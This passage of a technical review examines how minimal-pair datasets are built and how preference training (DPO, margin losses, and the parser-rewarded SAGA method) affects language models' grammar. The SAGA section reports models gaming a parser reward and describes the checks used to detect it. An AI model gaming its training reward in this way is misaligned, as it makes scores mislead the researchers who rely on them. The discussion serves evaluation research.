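Twenty linguistics students then reviewed 2,350 pairs, about 50 from each set. They saw both sentences and the name of the intended contrast, and judged whether the pair isolated that contrast. This check was more demanding than BLiMP's, in which raters only picked the better sentence. A pair failed if both sentences were grammatical, the edit changed more than one thing, or the pair was implausible. The students accepted 94.35% of the pairs. The acceptance rate was much lower for some sets, including one that changes the case of a noun after a verbal noun like "blowing" (78%) and one that replaces words like "never" with words like "ever" (80%).

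Taktasheva and colleagues also had 144 native speakers choose the grammatical sentence in each of 2,350 pairs. They agreed with the labels more than 95% of the time in every set, including the two that the students had given lower scores. Most of the faulty pairs in those two sets seem to be labelled correctly but fail to isolate the contrast, a fault that a forced-choice test alone would have missed.

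Building pairs from real text does not guarantee good ones, but it compares well with using templates here. Taktasheva and colleagues manually checked the Russian pairs in CLAMS, a template-based rival to their own dataset. They judged 20% implausible and found that another 15% did not isolate the contrast.

Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues (2025) built *UrBLiMP* by searching a treebank of 7,854 Urdu sentences for patterns instead of dependency links. The pattern (VC (VBF) (AUXP)), for example, finds a verb followed by an auxiliary phrase. If the verb has the habitual ending "-ta", the program replaces the progressive auxiliary "raha" with "cuka", which marks a completed action and can't follow that ending. The treebank had too few suitable sentences, so they also ran text searches on a corpus of 735 million tokens and cleaned the results by hand. Seventeen native speakers agreed with the labels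 96.10% of the time. Each speaker judged about 190 pairs, and each judged pair had at least three judges, so the agreement figure covers at most about 1,100 of the 5,696 pairs.

### LIT and the English Resource Grammar

Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, edit a representation of a sentence's meaning and use the English Resource Grammar to generate the new wording. The grammar is a set of handwritten rules that took more than twenty years to develop. A program can use it to turn a sentence into a meaning representation, or to turn a meaning representation back into sentences.

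For "Alice saw Bob", the representation contains a person named Alice, a person named Bob, and a past event of seeing that connects them. A pointer marks the seeing as the main statement. To put the emphasis on Alice, LIT makes three changes:

1. It adds a statement with the verb "be" that picks out Alice and has the seeing as its content.
2. It moves the pointer from the seeing to this new statement.
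3. It makes the new statement the main event of the sentence, in the present tense.

The grammar then produces "It is Alice who saw Bob." The grammar supplies the word order and the word "who", which the edit does not specify. If the grammar allows several wordings, GPT-2 selects the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

An edit can also produce a representation that no English sentence expresses. Adding both "may" and a future tense would give "Alice may will see Bob", but the grammar has no rule for two such auxiliaries in a row, so LIT never generates this string. This filter removes the kind of ungrammatical sentence that MultiBLiMP creates, and LIT therefore cannot supply the bad half of a grammar pair. Its pairs differ in meaning, such as "Alice is driving a car" and "Alice may be driving a car", and which sentence is better depends on the prompt or task.

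Li and colleagues used natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. They wrote rules for how each edit changes the answer. Under one rule, for instance, adding "may" to the first sentence always makes the answer "open". Three experts checked 100 edited pairs and agreed with the rules on 79% of them, and on 76% of those where the edit was supposed to change the answer. The rule about mismatched tenses fails, for example, on "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating", because the first sentence still contradicts the second.

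They then trained classifiers on the original and edited data together. The accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, rose from 15% to 99% on pairs with "may" and stayed at about 90% on the original test. But the same rule produced the labels for both training and the "may" test. If experts reject about a quarter of such labels, a model that matches 99% of them has learned the rule, including its mistakes. Li and colleagues concede that the models may simply have memorised that "may" goes with "open". This was ordinary supervised training, but preference labels from a faulty rule would carry the same risk.

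Li and colleagues say, however, that the grammar slightly overgenerates, meaning it allows some ungrammatical sentences, and that it cannot exclude unnatural ones, especially passives. They had three graduate students rate 50 sentences for each type of edit used in training. A majority of the raters accepted all the sentences with "may", 98% of those that combined a future tense with a passive, and 82% of those that combined a past tense with a passive. All three raters agreed on only 66% of the past passives. One published example of a passive is "It is not the man that a hat is being worn by."

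Even when the output is grammatical, an edit can change more than its target. In the list of examples, the future-tense edit turns "Two guards are standing at the exit" into "Two guards will stand at the exit", which also removes the "-ing" form. The past-tense edit turns "There is two cats outside" into "There were two cats outside", which also corrects an agreement error.

LIT could transform both sentences in only about 20% of the inference pairs. The grammar fails more often on complicated sentences, so the output over-represents simple ones.

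### Failures and the checks that catch them

The invented pairs below are all invalid, because the edited sentence is acceptable. A program would label each of them as an agreement error.

| Chosen / rejected | What went wrong | Re-parsing | Lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of the wall / walls matches the floor | The parser took "wall" for the subject | unlikely to catch it | misses it |
| The committee is / are divided | British English allows both | misses it | misses it |
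| The carpenter saws / saw the plank | "Saw" is also the past tense of "see" | may catch it | catches it |
| We met the sisters of the teacher who live / lives in Rome | "Who" can also refer to the teacher | may catch it | misses it |

In the first pair, the program was meant to break the agreement by making the subject plural, but it changed the wrong noun. Parsing the edited sentence probably won't reveal this, because the same parser will probably link "walls" to "matches" and report the intended error. Comparing the original with a lexicon, as RuBLiMP does, exposes a wrong link only if the two nouns differ in number, and here both are singular. It is safer to change the verb, as MultiBLiMP does, because "The colour of the wall match the floor" is ungrammatical whichever noun the parser picked.

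Both automatic checks wrongly confirm that "the committee are" is ungrammatical, because they apply the same rule as the generator. The lexicon lists "committee" as singular, and the parser finds a singular subject with a plural verb. MultiBLiMP's count of agreeing verbs wouldn't help much, since collective nouns are a small minority of singular subjects. A list of exceptions, like RuBLiMP's list of job titles, would fix the problem, but somebody has to think of each exception first. Even a human reviewer may miss this one, since many Americans would call "the committee are" a mistake.

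The lexicon works better for "saw". UniMorph lists it both as a present-tense plural of "to saw" and as the past tense of "see", which is the same for every subject. A program can reject an edited form if another entry for that form agrees with the subject. It has to search the whole lexicon because that entry may belong to a different word.

Only a parser or a person can detect the second reading in the sentence about Rome, because the lexicon lists the features of "lives" but does not show which noun "who" refers to. A parser run on the edited sentence from scratch may link "who lives" to "teacher" and correctly find no error.

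Parsers also find normal structures for ungrammatical sentences, and they are designed to do so. *Robustness Evaluation of Two CCG, a PCFG and a Link Grammar Parsers* (2008) describes a robust parser as one that recovers from errors in its input and still gives the best analysis it can. *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) reports a test in which Foster compared the parses of ungrammatical sentences with those of their corrected versions. The parser gave a third of the ungrammatical sentences an exactly correct parse. Having a parse therefore does not show that a sentence is grammatical.

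A check can still work if it compares the features of the linked words, as L'AMBRE does, provided the parser identifies those features correctly. Pratapa and colleagues tested this on Czech, Greek and Turkish by changing one word per sentence to a form that differed in exactly one feature, which is nearly how MultiBLiMP makes its pairs. A standard tool's accuracy at identifying grammatical features fell by more than 30% on the changed words. The tool had been trained on correct text, where a plural subject almost always comes with a plural verb, and may have inferred the verb's number from its surroundings. Retraining the tool on both correct sentences and ones with planted errors improved its accuracy significantly, without reducing its accuracy on correct text.

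If a dataset builder filters pairs by re-parsing them, this weakness removes valid pairs whose errors the parser misses. The remaining labels are no less accurate, but the dataset becomes biased toward errors that parsers detect easily. The weakness matters more in a project like SAGA, where a parser's score is the training reward. For simple agreement edits, a program can avoid the problem by keeping the links from the original parse and taking the new word's features from a lexicon, which lists "walks" as singular regardless of the surrounding words.

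## Training on agreement errors and on length-matched dialogue pairs

Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, trained language models on agreement pairs three years before DPO existed. As in MultiBLiMP, a program made each pair by taking a human-written sentence and giving one verb the wrong number. The sentences came from Wikipedia. For example, the program paired "An industrial park with several companies is located in the close vicinity" with a copy that has "are" instead of "is".

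The program doesn't need to parse sentences, because it changes every present-tense verb regardless of which noun is the subject. A tagger, which labels each word with its part of speech, finds the verbs, and a small software library switches them between singular and plural. The program also swaps "themselves" with "himself" or "herself". Noji and Takamura don't report checking the resulting pairs, so correct British sentences like "The committee are divided" may well have ended up among the errors.

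### A margin between the right and the wrong verb

The models were LSTMs, the usual type of network for language before transformers, with about 40 million parameters. They learned from 80 million tokens of Wikipedia, starting from scratch. Throughout this training they practised predicting the next word as usual, and an additional loss penalised them whenever the wrong verb was too probable. If $h$ stands for the words before the verb, $v$ for the right form and $v^*$ for the wrong one, the additional loss is

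$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - [\log p(v \mid h) - \log p(v^* \mid h)]\big).$$

The number $\delta$ is the gap that the model should reach. In the earlier example about dogs, "bark" had a log-probability of −5 and "barks" had −5.5, so the gap is 0.5 and the loss is 9.5 if $\delta = 10$. Once the gap reaches 10, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. This target is demanding, since it makes the right verb about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one, but it worked best. When Noji and Takamura raised $\delta$ to 15, accuracy dropped, especially on pronouns like "themselves".

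They compared this word-level margin with three alternatives:

- A sentence-level margin uses the same formula, but with the log-probabilities of the two whole sentences.
- An "unlikelihood" loss lowers the probability of the wrong verb without comparing it to the right one. It had little effect until they multiplied it by 1,000.
- A number-prediction loss makes the model guess from the preceding words whether the verb will be singular or plural. It never uses the wrong verb.

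The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over five training runs, on Marvin and Linzen's template-generated test set. The examples for prepositional phrases and long coordinations are invented.

| Construction | Example | No extra loss | Word margin | Sentence margin | Unlikelihood | Number prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The author near the guards laughs | 92.6 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 92.7 |
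| Subject relative clause | The authors that like the chef laugh | 91.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 97.1 | 91.9 |
| Object relative clause | The authors that the chef likes laugh | 84.5 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 88.7 | 86.3 |
| The same without "that" | The authors the chef likes laugh | 75.7 | 89.4 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 78.6 |
| Long coordination | The author writes every day and likes films | 82.2 | 99.0 | 94.5 | 90.0 | 83.9 |
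| Perplexity (lower is better) | | 49.5 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 50.3 | 49.6 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, here held-out Wikipedia. A value of 50 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. The word-level margin raised perplexity by less than one point. The sentence-level margin was nearly as accurate but raised perplexity by 6.9 points according to the results table (the text says 4.9). Noji and Takamura could not explain the increase.

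Object relative clauses remained difficult. The training text had about 107,000 of them, against 373,000 subject relative clauses, so the models may have seen too few. To test this, Noji and Takamura added up to 680,000 sentences containing object relative clauses. Even then, the best average accuracy was 97.1%, compared with 99.8% on subject relative clauses that used the same words. Noji and Takamura suspect a limitation of LSTMs. The pairs with swapped pronouns also did not help across an object relative clause, where accuracy fell from 74.9% to 73.9%.

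### The margin loss beside DPO

Both losses widen the gap between a good and a bad text, but the margin loss measures the gap itself, while DPO measures how much the gap has changed since training began. If a model starts out favouring "bark" over "barks" by 12, the pair has no effect under the margin loss, but DPO still trains on it like any other pair.

The margin loss also has a constant gradient with respect to the gap until the gap reaches its target, where the gradient drops to zero, while DPO's gradient shrinks gradually. With $\beta = 0.1$, after the gap has grown by 10, the sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient is still $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$, compared with 0.5 at the start.

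Noji and Takamura had no reference model to discourage drift, but their models kept training on ordinary text. This rewarded them for predicting the right verb, which probably kept its probability from falling along with the wrong verb's. Some later preference training also includes an ordinary language-modelling loss. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), the call for papers for a yearly competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears, describes a preference-trained baseline that adds this loss on the chosen text, with a weight of 0.2.

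Standard DPO compares whole responses, like the sentence-level margin. It comes close to the word-level version if "The dogs" is the prompt and the responses are just "bark" and "barks". This avoids any effect on the words after the verb, but it doesn't work for every contrast. "No authors have ever been popular" and "Most authors have ever been popular" differ in their first word, so nothing before it makes "Most" wrong, and a word-level loss would only teach the model to start sentences with "No".

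Noji and Takamura therefore made no training pairs for "ever" and used it to check for side effects. With the word-level margin, accuracy on simple sentences containing "ever" fell from 99.2% to 97.7%, a drop within the variation between training runs.

### Verbs and constructions without training pairs

The high scores could mean that the models learned agreement, or that they memorised which form of each verb to prefer in which kind of sentence. The models probably didn't rely on template shortcuts, because the training pairs came from Wikipedia and only the test came from templates. To see how far the training generalised, Noji and Takamura trained more models without some of the pairs. One set of models got no pairs for the 13 verbs in the test. Others got pairs for those verbs but none for one construction, such as verbs after a subject relative clause.

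Accuracy fell only a little for prepositional phrases and subject relative clauses in both experiments. Object relative clauses suffered more when their own pairs were missing. On long coordinations, accuracy dropped from 99.0% to about 90%, but most of that loss came from the verb "like":

| Long coordinations | All verbs | Second verb is "like" | Other second verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 82.2 | 13.0 | 89.9 |
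| All pairs | 99.0 | 94.0 | 99.6 |
| No pairs for the test verbs | 90.8 | 51.0 | 95.2 |
| No pairs for this construction | 90.1 | 50.0 | 94.6 |

Noji and Takamura's explanation is that "like" is usually a preposition in Wikipedia, so it rarely appears as a verb in the models' training data. When Noji and Takamura also excluded sentences whose first verb was "likes", the models trained without pairs for the test verbs scored 99.2%, those trained without pairs for the construction scored 98.0%, and those trained with no extra loss scored 93.5%.

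This is good evidence that training on agreement errors strengthens a rule that models apply to new verbs and, to a lesser degree, new constructions. The models still read correct sentences with these verbs and constructions in their ordinary training text, so they did not have to learn them from the pairs alone. Noji and Takamura also infer that negative examples can be "noisy", but their experiments removed pairs and never added wrong labels. The results therefore support training on incomplete data more than training on faulty data.

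Two studies give some reason to expect similar transfer in transformers, although neither trained a model on pairs. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identified the 1% of units most involved in each BLiMP phenomenon and found that the units for different kinds of agreement overlapped. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) amplified several attention heads (components that move information between words) that help Pythia 1B link a word like "who" to its gap. This also improved subject-verb agreement, but only in sentences with a distractor between subject and verb.

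### Real and random replies of equal length

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, used DPO itself, on much looser pairs. They first trained a model with 135 million parameters on 10 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. For the preference pairs, they took exchanges that the model had not seen:

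1. The caregiver's remark is the prompt, for example "what is that?"
2. The child's real answer is the chosen response: "it looks like a gun."
3. A random child utterance from elsewhere in the transcripts is the rejected response: "you do it like that."
4. The two responses must have the same length, so that the model can't learn to prefer longer or shorter replies.
5. A filter removes pairs in which the child repeats words from the caregiver's remark, so that word overlap doesn't give the answer away.

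This left about 26,000 pairs, of which 18,000 were used for training and 8,000 for testing. Padovani and colleagues call them minimal pairs, but the two replies have little in common except their length. They are meant to differ in whether they fit the conversation, which depends on the whole reply. The label can also be doubtful. When one mother says "I think they just throw it on the side", the real answer is "you know what Mom?", which would fit almost anywhere.

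After DPO, the model preferred the real reply in 68.4% of the held-out pairs, up from 64.3%. With 8,000 pairs, the choice of pairs alone would typically shift a score by about half a point, so the gain is probably real, although it comes from a single training run. Padovani and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with four rewards, such as word overlap with a larger model's reply, but all four lowered the score on these pairs.

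Training on these pairs did not improve grammar. The score fell from 56.1% to 55.6% on BLiMP and from 65.5% to 64.8% on Zorro, a similar test restricted to words found in CHILDES. Most other standard benchmark scores changed little, apart from a two-point gain in keeping track of objects in a story. The lack of improvement in grammar is unsurprising, because both replies in each pair are real child utterances, so the rejected one should be just as grammatical on average. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether pairs that do contrast grammar would improve it.

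It is also unclear how much the model learned about conversation. Drawing both replies from the same transcripts is a useful control, because a bias toward common phrases should help as often as it hurts. But the repetition filter, which seems to apply only to the real reply, may have introduced a new clue. In the eight example pairs that Padovani and colleagues print, no chosen reply repeats a word from the prompt, but four rejected replies do, as in "can you say that?" followed by "yeah I want that too". A model could then do better, both in training and on the held-out pairs, by rejecting replies that repeat a word from the prompt. Eight examples are too few to show how large the problem is, but counting repeated words in the full dataset would settle it.

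### Synthetic replies

In a second dataset, Llama-3.2-3B, a larger model from Meta, wrote the chosen replies. It was prompted to answer as a young child, briefly and without repeating the mother's words. The rejected replies were again random utterances by real children, but they no longer matched the chosen replies in length.

The model learned to separate these pairs faster than the natural ones, but its score on the real held-out pairs rose only from 64.3% to 64.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Its score on Zorro fell to 62.7%. Padovani and colleagues conclude that language models can imitate the surface features of child speech but not a real exchange between parent and child.

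Another possible explanation is that the model learned to recognise Llama's style, which can lower its loss because Llama wrote every chosen reply and a child spoke every rejected one. Capitalisation is an especially easy clue in the printed examples, where Llama writes "i" ("i can do it!") and the transcripts have "I" ("I get this hole"). Such clues would explain both the fast progress in training and the small gain on pairs in which both replies came from children. Having Llama also write the rejected replies, in answer to other remarks, would remove the difference in style.

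### DPO on grammar pairs

A search of the literature found no experiment that applied DPO to BLiMP or to similar template-made pairs. Such an experiment would need few resources, because *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) notes that the software that generated BLiMP is public, so anyone can produce new pairs for training. The closest use of BLiMP is in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024), which trains a classifier to identify the grammatical sentence when given both sentences of a pair. This does not show which sentence the model would write.

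The closest experiment with DPO is in *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025). They trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Mistral on 153 pairs selected by hand from a collection of sentences with acceptability labels. Each training prompt contained both sentences and an instruction to choose the grammatical one. In the test, the model had to classify a single sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical.

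DPO lowered the model's accuracy in judging whether single sentences were grammatical, from 76.6% to 72.6% on sentences similar to the training data and from 72.9% to 67.2% on less similar ones. Bondar and colleagues attribute the drop to the small dataset and a memory-saving training method that changes only a small set of added weights. The change of task may also have contributed, since judging one sentence requires a fixed standard for what counts as grammatical, which the model doesn't need when choosing between two.

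They mainly wanted to add information from eye tracking. Readers' eyes linger on errors and jump back more often, so the difference in eye movements between two sentences indicates how serious the error is. They added a loss that used this difference to push the model's internal representations of the two sentences apart. With the same 153 pairs, accuracy then rose to 80.2% on similar sentences and 79.3% on less similar ones. The pairs evidently had some use, but the improvement required measurements from 38 readers, which a generator cannot supply.

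Small datasets have produced weak results with DPO elsewhere too. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets, using between 65 and 325 pairs. Scores rose by at most 0.28 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference text. The largest set, which reused 65 prompts with slightly different rejected continuations, brought no gain. A template generator that drew on too few sentences would produce similar data.

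## A parser as the judge of preference: SAGA in three Nordic languages

*SAGA*, by Hoda Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues, uses DPO with parser-based labels to improve a language model's grammar. The model writes several continuations of the same text, a parser scores them, and a high-scoring and a low-scoring one become a preference pair. SAGA does not insert errors into the text, whereas MultiBLiMP uses a program that finds where to insert them from the parse. The languages are Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian Bokmål, the more widely used of Norway's two written standards.

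### From candidates to a preference pair

The main model is GPT-SW3-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from a large share of Nordic text. One round of training, called a pass, works like this:

1. A program takes 20,000 sentences in the language and uses the first four to six tokens of each as a prompt.
2. The model writes 8 continuations per prompt in Danish and 16 in Icelandic and Norwegian.
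3. A formula gives each continuation a reward.
4. The continuation with the highest reward becomes the chosen response. To find the rejected one, the program works out the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for that prompt, and takes whichever weaker continuation comes nearest to $\mu - 2\sigma$.
5. The program discards the pair if the two rewards differ by less than a threshold $\delta$. This is 0.15 for Icelandic, 0.10 for Norwegian, and 0.15 and later 0.25 for Danish.
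6. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs with $\beta = 0.1$, and the next pass starts from the result.

Both responses come from the model in training, which makes these on-policy pairs. For Danish and Norwegian, the parser belongs to spaCy, a widely used software library, and the reward for a continuation $g$ is

$$R(g) = 0.5 + 0.5\,\big(0.5\,c + 0.3\,d + 0.2\,m\big).$$

Here $c$ is the share of sentences with a valid parse, meaning one with a single main verb at the root, a subject and at least five tokens. The depth $d$ is the number of links from the main verb down to the most deeply embedded word, averaged over the valid sentences, divided by five and capped at one. The diversity term $m$ is the share of distinct words within a sliding window of 20 tokens. A continuation with no valid sentences gets −1.

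Icelandic has its own parser, Greynir, whose handwritten grammar rejects errors of case and agreement. The formula becomes

$$R(g) = 0.8\,\big(0.5 + 0.5\,c\,\bar{s}\big) + 0.2\,m,$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of $\sigma(s/50)$ over the parsed sentences, $s$ is Greynir's own score for its analysis, and this $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss.

Two published outputs can serve as a worked pair. The prompt means "We wandered back downtown where". Before training, the model continued with "við vorum að fá okkur kaffi og spjallaði" ("we were getting coffee and chatted") and a few more words. The verb "spjallaði" is singular, although its subject "við" ("we") is plural. After training, it wrote "við náðum að fá okkur kaffi áður en við fórum inn á flugvöll", which has no agreement error and means that the group had time for coffee before going to the airport. Suppose both had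 been among the 16 candidates for one prompt. If Greynir rejects the first because of its verb, the reward is −1. The second contains 12 different words out of 13, so $m \approx 0.92$. With an invented parse score of 50, $\bar{s} \approx 0.73$ and

$$R = 0.8 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.73) + 0.2 \times 0.92 \approx 0.88.$$

The gap is 1.88, far above the threshold, so the pair stays in.

### A clear label on a loose pair

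A minimal pair would keep the first sentence and change only "spjallaði" to the plural "spjölluðum". In the pair above, the topic, the length and most of the words change too. DPO compares whole responses, so this pair encourages the model to mention airports as well as to fix the verb. Over thousands of prompts, incidental differences like this should mostly cancel out, since airports are as likely to appear in bad sentences as in good ones, but differences that correlate with the parser's score, such as length, do not.

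The threshold selects for a large difference in score, but it doesn't make the texts more alike. Researchers disagree about whether a large difference is desirable. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes one camp that maximises the difference in quality and another that prefers fine distinctions. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) gives evidence for the first. When its chosen responses scored two standard deviations above the mean, rejected responses one standard deviation above the mean worked much worse than those two below it, which is where SAGA takes its rejected responses.

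This is a weak argument against minimal pairs. When a general reward model gives two texts similar scores, the label is often doubtful. "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks" differ by only one letter, but the first is clearly better.

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues want the threshold to remove pairs whose ranking a small parser error could reverse. Judging from the formula, it seems to mostly keep pairs in which the rejected continuation at least partly failed to parse. The scores of two Danish continuations made up entirely of valid sentences can differ by at most 0.25, and an ordinary difference, such as a depth of four instead of three, changes the score by only 0.03. A continuation with no valid sentence scores at least 1.5 points lower than one made up entirely of valid sentences.

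The $\mu - 2\sigma$ rule, which is meant to avoid using degenerate outliers as rejected responses, has a similar limit. If seven Danish candidates score 0.93 and one fails, $\mu - 2\sigma$ is about −0.59, and the failed candidate is the closest to that value. All failures score −1, so the rule does not distinguish a sentence with one wrong ending from gibberish.

The threshold should therefore matter more as the model improves. If failures were independent, all eight candidates would be valid for about 5% of prompts at Danish's starting parse rate of 69%, and for about 60% at the 94% it reaches after two passes. Without a threshold, those prompts would supply pairs of valid continuations that differ only in depth and diversity. In Danish, removing the threshold lowered the final parse rate from 99.5% to 95.5% and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.8 to 32.7. In Icelandic, where the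 model stopped improving after one pass, training worked about as well without a threshold.

### Parse rates and repeated passes

The table shows the percentage of continuations with at least one validly parsed sentence. Stanza, the second parser, was trained on different data and was never used for the reward.

| Training | Reward parser | Stanza |
|---|---|---|
| Danish, none | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Danish, SAGA, one pass | 87.3 | – |
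| Danish, SAGA, two passes | 93.8 | 99.0 |
| Danish, SAGA, four passes (mean of six runs) | 96.9 | – |
| Icelandic, none | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| Icelandic, DPO on corrupted sentences | 59.7 | 76.5 |
| Icelandic, GRPO | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Icelandic, sDPO | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| Icelandic, SAGA, one pass | 88.7 | 80.3 |
| Icelandic, SAGA, two passes | 85.4 | 72.0 |
| Norwegian, none | 66.5 | 89.0 |
| Norwegian, SAGA, one pass | 94.5 | 97.5 |

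GRPO and sDPO are online methods that sample new text at every training step and score it with the same Greynir reward. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and sDPO weights each pair's loss by the score of the chosen response.

The Danish and Norwegian gains are large on both parsers, but they are weaker evidence about agreement than the Icelandic results, because spaCy often gives the same tree to a correct sentence and one with an agreement error. In Icelandic, the gain measured with Stanza, the independent parser, is 4.5 points in a single run and averages 3.3 over three runs. With 400 continuations, each Stanza figure has a standard error of about two points, so the single-run gain could be due to chance.

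DPO on corrupted sentences is the baseline closest to training on minimal pairs. Each pair had a clean sentence and a damaged copy, neither sampled from the model. This training lowered the Greynir rate by 10.7 points and left the Stanza rate almost unchanged. The same kind of DPO without a threshold reached 85.6% on Greynir and 80.8% on Stanza when it used the model's own continuations. This suggests that training on pairs from a template or an edited treebank may also work poorly, though the evidence is a single experiment. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues don't describe how they damaged the sentences, so the pairs may have been far from minimal.

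They also didn't test SAGA on minimal pairs. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) tested a related method on them, fine-tuning small models of child language with a learned grammar scorer as the reward. The models' scores on minimal pairs improved, as did the grammar of the text they generated. Rewarding the grammar of whole utterances can thus strengthen the distinctions that minimal pairs test.

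To test whether SAGA's results depend on one model, the researchers repeated the first pass with three others. NorMistral-7B and Viking-13B were trained on Nordic text, while Phi-4-14B is a general multilingual model. The figures come from the reward parser, and some of the prompts were harder than those in the first table.

| Model | Danish | Icelandic | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3-1.3B | 54.5 → 70.6 | 70.4 → 88.7 | 46.9 → 74.2 |
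| NorMistral-7B | – | – | 55.9 → 70.6 |
| Viking-13B | 57.8 → 69.2 | 64.5 → 83.1 | 44.0 → 69.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 59.5 → 68.6 | 55.0 → 86.6 | 46.7 → 68.6 |

Every score rises, and the smallest model ends highest in all three languages. However, the score is also the training reward, so training would be expected to raise it. The researchers attribute the largest gain, Phi-4's in Icelandic, to gaming the parser.

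### Short sentences and other ways to a high score

The obvious way to raise a parse rate is to write short, simple sentences. "A dog ran away quickly" has five words, a subject and a main verb. It has a depth of 2 and no repeated words, so the Danish formula gives it 0.91. A far more elaborate sentence, with a depth of 5 and a diversity of 0.9, gets only 0.99.

The diversity term penalises repetition. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues say it also penalises overly simple text, but it can't, because a short sentence rarely repeats a word and so scores close to the maximum. In Danish and Norwegian, the five-token minimum and the depth term guard against simple sentences. The depth term is small but effective, since the best candidate becomes the chosen response and the deeper of two valid continuations usually wins. The Icelandic formula has neither the five-token minimum nor the depth term.

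The models wrote more after training. In the samples for native speakers, the average continuation rose from 12.8 to 16.4 words in Icelandic and from 10.2 to 13.0 in Danish. Any bias is therefore towards long sentences.

The diversity term does help against repetitive and unnatural text. When the researchers dropped it from the four-pass Danish recipe, 98.5% of continuations still parsed, but perplexity rose from 19.8 to 32.5. In a separate Danish run with the parser reward alone, diversity fell from 0.903 to 0.831 and the parse rate dropped to 61%, below the untrained model's. Replacing the graded scores with pass-or-fail labels was about as bad, with 69% of continuations parsing and diversity falling to 0.66. That is surprising if the threshold mostly keeps pairs of a valid and a failed continuation anyway. Graded scores probably help because they still determine which valid continuation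 becomes the chosen one, whereas under pass-or-fail labels a dull, repetitive sentence scores the same as a rich one.

The team also checks each finished model for gaming. It flags a model if diversity has fallen by more than 0.10, if more than 15% of four-token sequences are repeats, or if the reward parser rates the model's sentences much higher than Stanza does. For the last check, the team subtracts Stanza's average quality score, $0.6c + 0.4d$, from the share of sentences that the reward parser accepts, and flags the model if the difference is above 0.20.

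This check would catch a Danish model that shifted to simple sentences. Suppose both parsers accept every sentence and the average depth is 2. If $d$ is scaled as in the reward, Stanza's quality score is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.76$ and the difference is 0.24. At a depth of 5 the difference is zero, so needlessly convoluted sentences would pass the check, and the reward also favours them. The difference stayed below 0.20 for the Danish and Norwegian SAGA models.

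The 0.20 limit does not work for Icelandic, because Stanza's Icelandic model was trained on texts from the 10th to 18th centuries and the difference is already 0.465 before the language model is trained. The researchers therefore flag an Icelandic model if its Greynir rate rises while its Stanza rate falls below the untrained model's. By this rule, they conclude that GRPO and sDPO game the parser and SAGA does not.

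The evidence for that contrast is weak. GRPO's Stanza rate is one point below the starting value, a difference of four continuations out of 400. SAGA's second pass meets the same criterion, with Greynir up by 15 points and Stanza down by 3.8, but is not flagged in the results table. Two of the five thresholds that the team tried in a separate comparison also meet the criterion. The team also selected the successful Icelandic version partly by its Stanza rate, as the paper acknowledges, so Stanza is a less independent check for Icelandic than for Danish and Norwegian. Stopping after one pass was sensible, but the team needed a second parser to know when to stop, and not every language has two parsers.

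### Costs outside grammar

Training on parser scores made the Icelandic model worse at reading comprehension. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.5% to 14.3%, a large loss for a gain of a few points on Stanza. Perplexity rose from 17.0 to 19.5.

Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues report better results on summarising Wikipedia articles, a task none of their models had been trained on. With a smaller GPT-SW3 model, the share of Danish summaries that parsed rose from 50.5% to 99.0%, and the Icelandic share from 34.0% to 49.0%. Plain DPO reduced the Icelandic share to 1.5%. The effect of training therefore carries over to another task, though these figures don't measure whether the summaries are accurate.

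The Danish training also carried over to Swedish. After one pass on Swedish pairs, a Danish SAGA model reached a parse rate of 97.0%, about the same as a model trained on Swedish alone, and had a lower perplexity (29.7 against 41.7).

### What native speakers judged

Native speakers compared 43 to 49 pairs of continuations per language, one from before training and one from after, without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the SAGA version in 80% of Icelandic judgements and 69% of Danish ones. Length probably doesn't explain this, because when SAGA's continuation was not the longer one, they still preferred it 77% of the time in Icelandic and 76% in Danish, although there were only 19 and 14 such pairs. In Norwegian they preferred it 52% of the time, no better than chance, but that test used NorMistral-7B with an extra training step, and the model's grammar was already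 close to perfect before SAGA training.

The speakers also rated grammar and fluency separately on a five-point scale. The Danish ratings rose by 0.70 for grammar and 0.50 for fluency. The Icelandic ratings rose by 0.51 for fluency but only 0.01 for grammar. Icelandic is the language whose parser rejects case and agreement errors, yet its speakers liked the new text better without finding it more grammatical. They probably preferred it for some reason other than the intended contrast, which can happen when the two continuations in a training pair can differ in any way.

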